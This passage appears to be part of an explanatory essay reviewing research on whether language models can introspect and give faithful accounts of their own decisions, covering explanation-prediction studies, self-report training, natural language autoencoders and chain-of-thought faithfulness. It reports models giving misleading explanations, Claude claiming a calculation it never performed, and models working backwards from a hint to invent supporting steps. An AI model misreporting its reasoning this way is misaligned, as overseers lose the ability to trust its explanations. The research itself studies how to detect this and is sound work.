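The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%. But for 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

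In predictions of people's income, explanations were misleading more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age, so the errors did not look like a systematic attempt to hide bias. Some errors arose because a model answered inconsistently, but this accounted for less than half of the shortfall in two models that the researchers checked.

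An explanation could help the predictor simply because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
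| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than outsiders' explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to how they decide. But the outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so an onlooker who knows only the question and the answer can supply most of what makes these explanations useful.

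Even the remaining advantage may not come from access to the decision. A model that gives education a lot of weight may also tend to mention education in its explanations, without using any information about how it reached the particular answer. Likewise, a person may explain her sister's choices better than a stranger could because they grew up with the same tastes. Some models could also have drawn on their private written reasoning, but this can't explain the advantage of the Gemma models, which don't write any.

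### Training models to report on themselves

Felix Binder and colleagues looked for privileged access more directly in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to imagined questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, and continued to do so after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. If all the first model's self-knowledge had come from the record, the second model should have done equally well.

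Comșa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and appeared only on short tasks. The model may also have gained it without observing how its answer comes about, by working out what it would answer and then reporting a feature of that answer. Similarly, you can predict which dessert you would order by imagining the menu and noticing which one appeals to you. A friend can't do this for you, but imagining the menu doesn't tell you why that dessert appeals. The second model may also have been at a disadvantage because it had to predict a system with different tendencies from its own.

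In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on examples of choices between options such as flats, loans and holidays. The researchers randomly set how much each feature should count in these choices, for example natural light compared with quiet surroundings. They then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, and the models' answers tracked the weights behind their choices. Training the models to report their weights made the reports more accurate, even for choices that this training didn't cover.

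Since the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from human writing, so these reports are harder to dismiss as imitation than an account of carrying the 1. But a model might imagine choosing between a few flats, notice that it prefers the brighter ones, and conclude that it cares about light. That would be self-perception of the kind Bem described, except that the choices would be imagined. The weights are also lasting tendencies, so a model could describe them correctly without knowing what produced a particular choice. To test whether it knows, an experimenter could alter its activations during one decision, leave its usual weights alone, and see whether its explanation of that decision changes.

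Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, Plunkett's models would be introspecting even if they inferred their weights this way, provided the weights helped cause the accurate report. Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature as their example because people have no such setting, so a model can't learn its current temperature from people's accounts of themselves. In one version of the example, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged its temperature from the sentence. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote of "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents", and answered "high".

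Another model could have drawn the same conclusions from the same sentences, so a model can pass this test with no more information about its own state than an onlooker has.

### Translating activations into English

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to avoid the problem by training a separate system to describe a model's activations. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. One turns an activation h into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

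Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can score well at reconstructing an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

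Šekrst and Geld compare the problem with choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues had recorded people's original choices, so they could show that people were defending a face they had rejected. Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers have no such record of a model's hidden goal or its belief that someone is testing it, the states safety researchers most want to detect.

The autoencoder's developers did check some descriptions by changing the model's activations. They edited a description to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", calculated how the edit changed the reconstructed activation, and added that difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about the state, but they say the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They propose labelling a claim about what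 a state does as a hypothesis until it has passed such a test.

The comparison with people is limited because the autoencoder is a separate system that interprets the model, so its mistakes don't show that the model itself would misreport its reasons. Šekrst and Geld liken it to the mindreading system in Carruthers's theory, but the autoencoder has much less information, since it receives only one activation from one layer.

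### Reasoning that helps to produce the answer

The shoppers explained their choice after making it, so the explanation could not have influenced it. A model's chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads it as it answers. Zaman and Srivastava measured how much difference this makes. Let x be a question and x′ the same question with a hint, and let c and c′ be the reasoning the model writes for each. If P is the probability of the hinted answer, then

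direct effect = P(x′, c) − P(x, c)

indirect effect = P(x, c′) − P(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written after seeing it. With the professor's remark, this reasoning made all three small models more likely to give the hinted answer on every set of questions, even though it didn't mention the professor. The indirect effect was generally larger than the direct effect with the black squares but generally smaller with the metadata, as one would expect if the model took the answer from the metadata and then wrote reasoning to support it.

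A chain of thought is therefore more like the inner speech of the worker who says "I'm leaving" to herself and stands up than like the shoppers' explanation. But it can still leave out an important influence on the answer. Picturing his daughter's delight may have led Dan to give her the ice cream sandwich, but it didn't show him that he favoured her. Similarly, a hint can steer a model's reasoning, and that reasoning can produce the answer without revealing the hint's influence.

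A model's written reasoning does not always determine the answer that follows it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer and produced intermediate steps that would lead to it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision. This happens to people too. Šekrst and Geld cite an analysis of 94 studies in which thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy, but having to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance.

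### Learning to describe oneself from other people

People also learn from others how to talk about their minds. But a child learns to say "I'm hungry" partly when she is hungry and her parents can see that she wants food, so her words become connected to her own state. A language model learns most of its vocabulary for minds from people describing theirs, and those people may have reached the same answers as the model by very different processes. Šekrst and Geld cite research on models at successive stages of training, which found that models acquire this vocabulary through training and not by reading their internal states.

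A model could still later connect the words to its own states. Binder's and Plunkett's teams trained models on reports whose accuracy depended on the model's own behaviour, a kind of training that ordinary text can't provide. Mayne and colleagues also examined successive versions of an open model, Olmo 3, and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during the training after its initial training on text.
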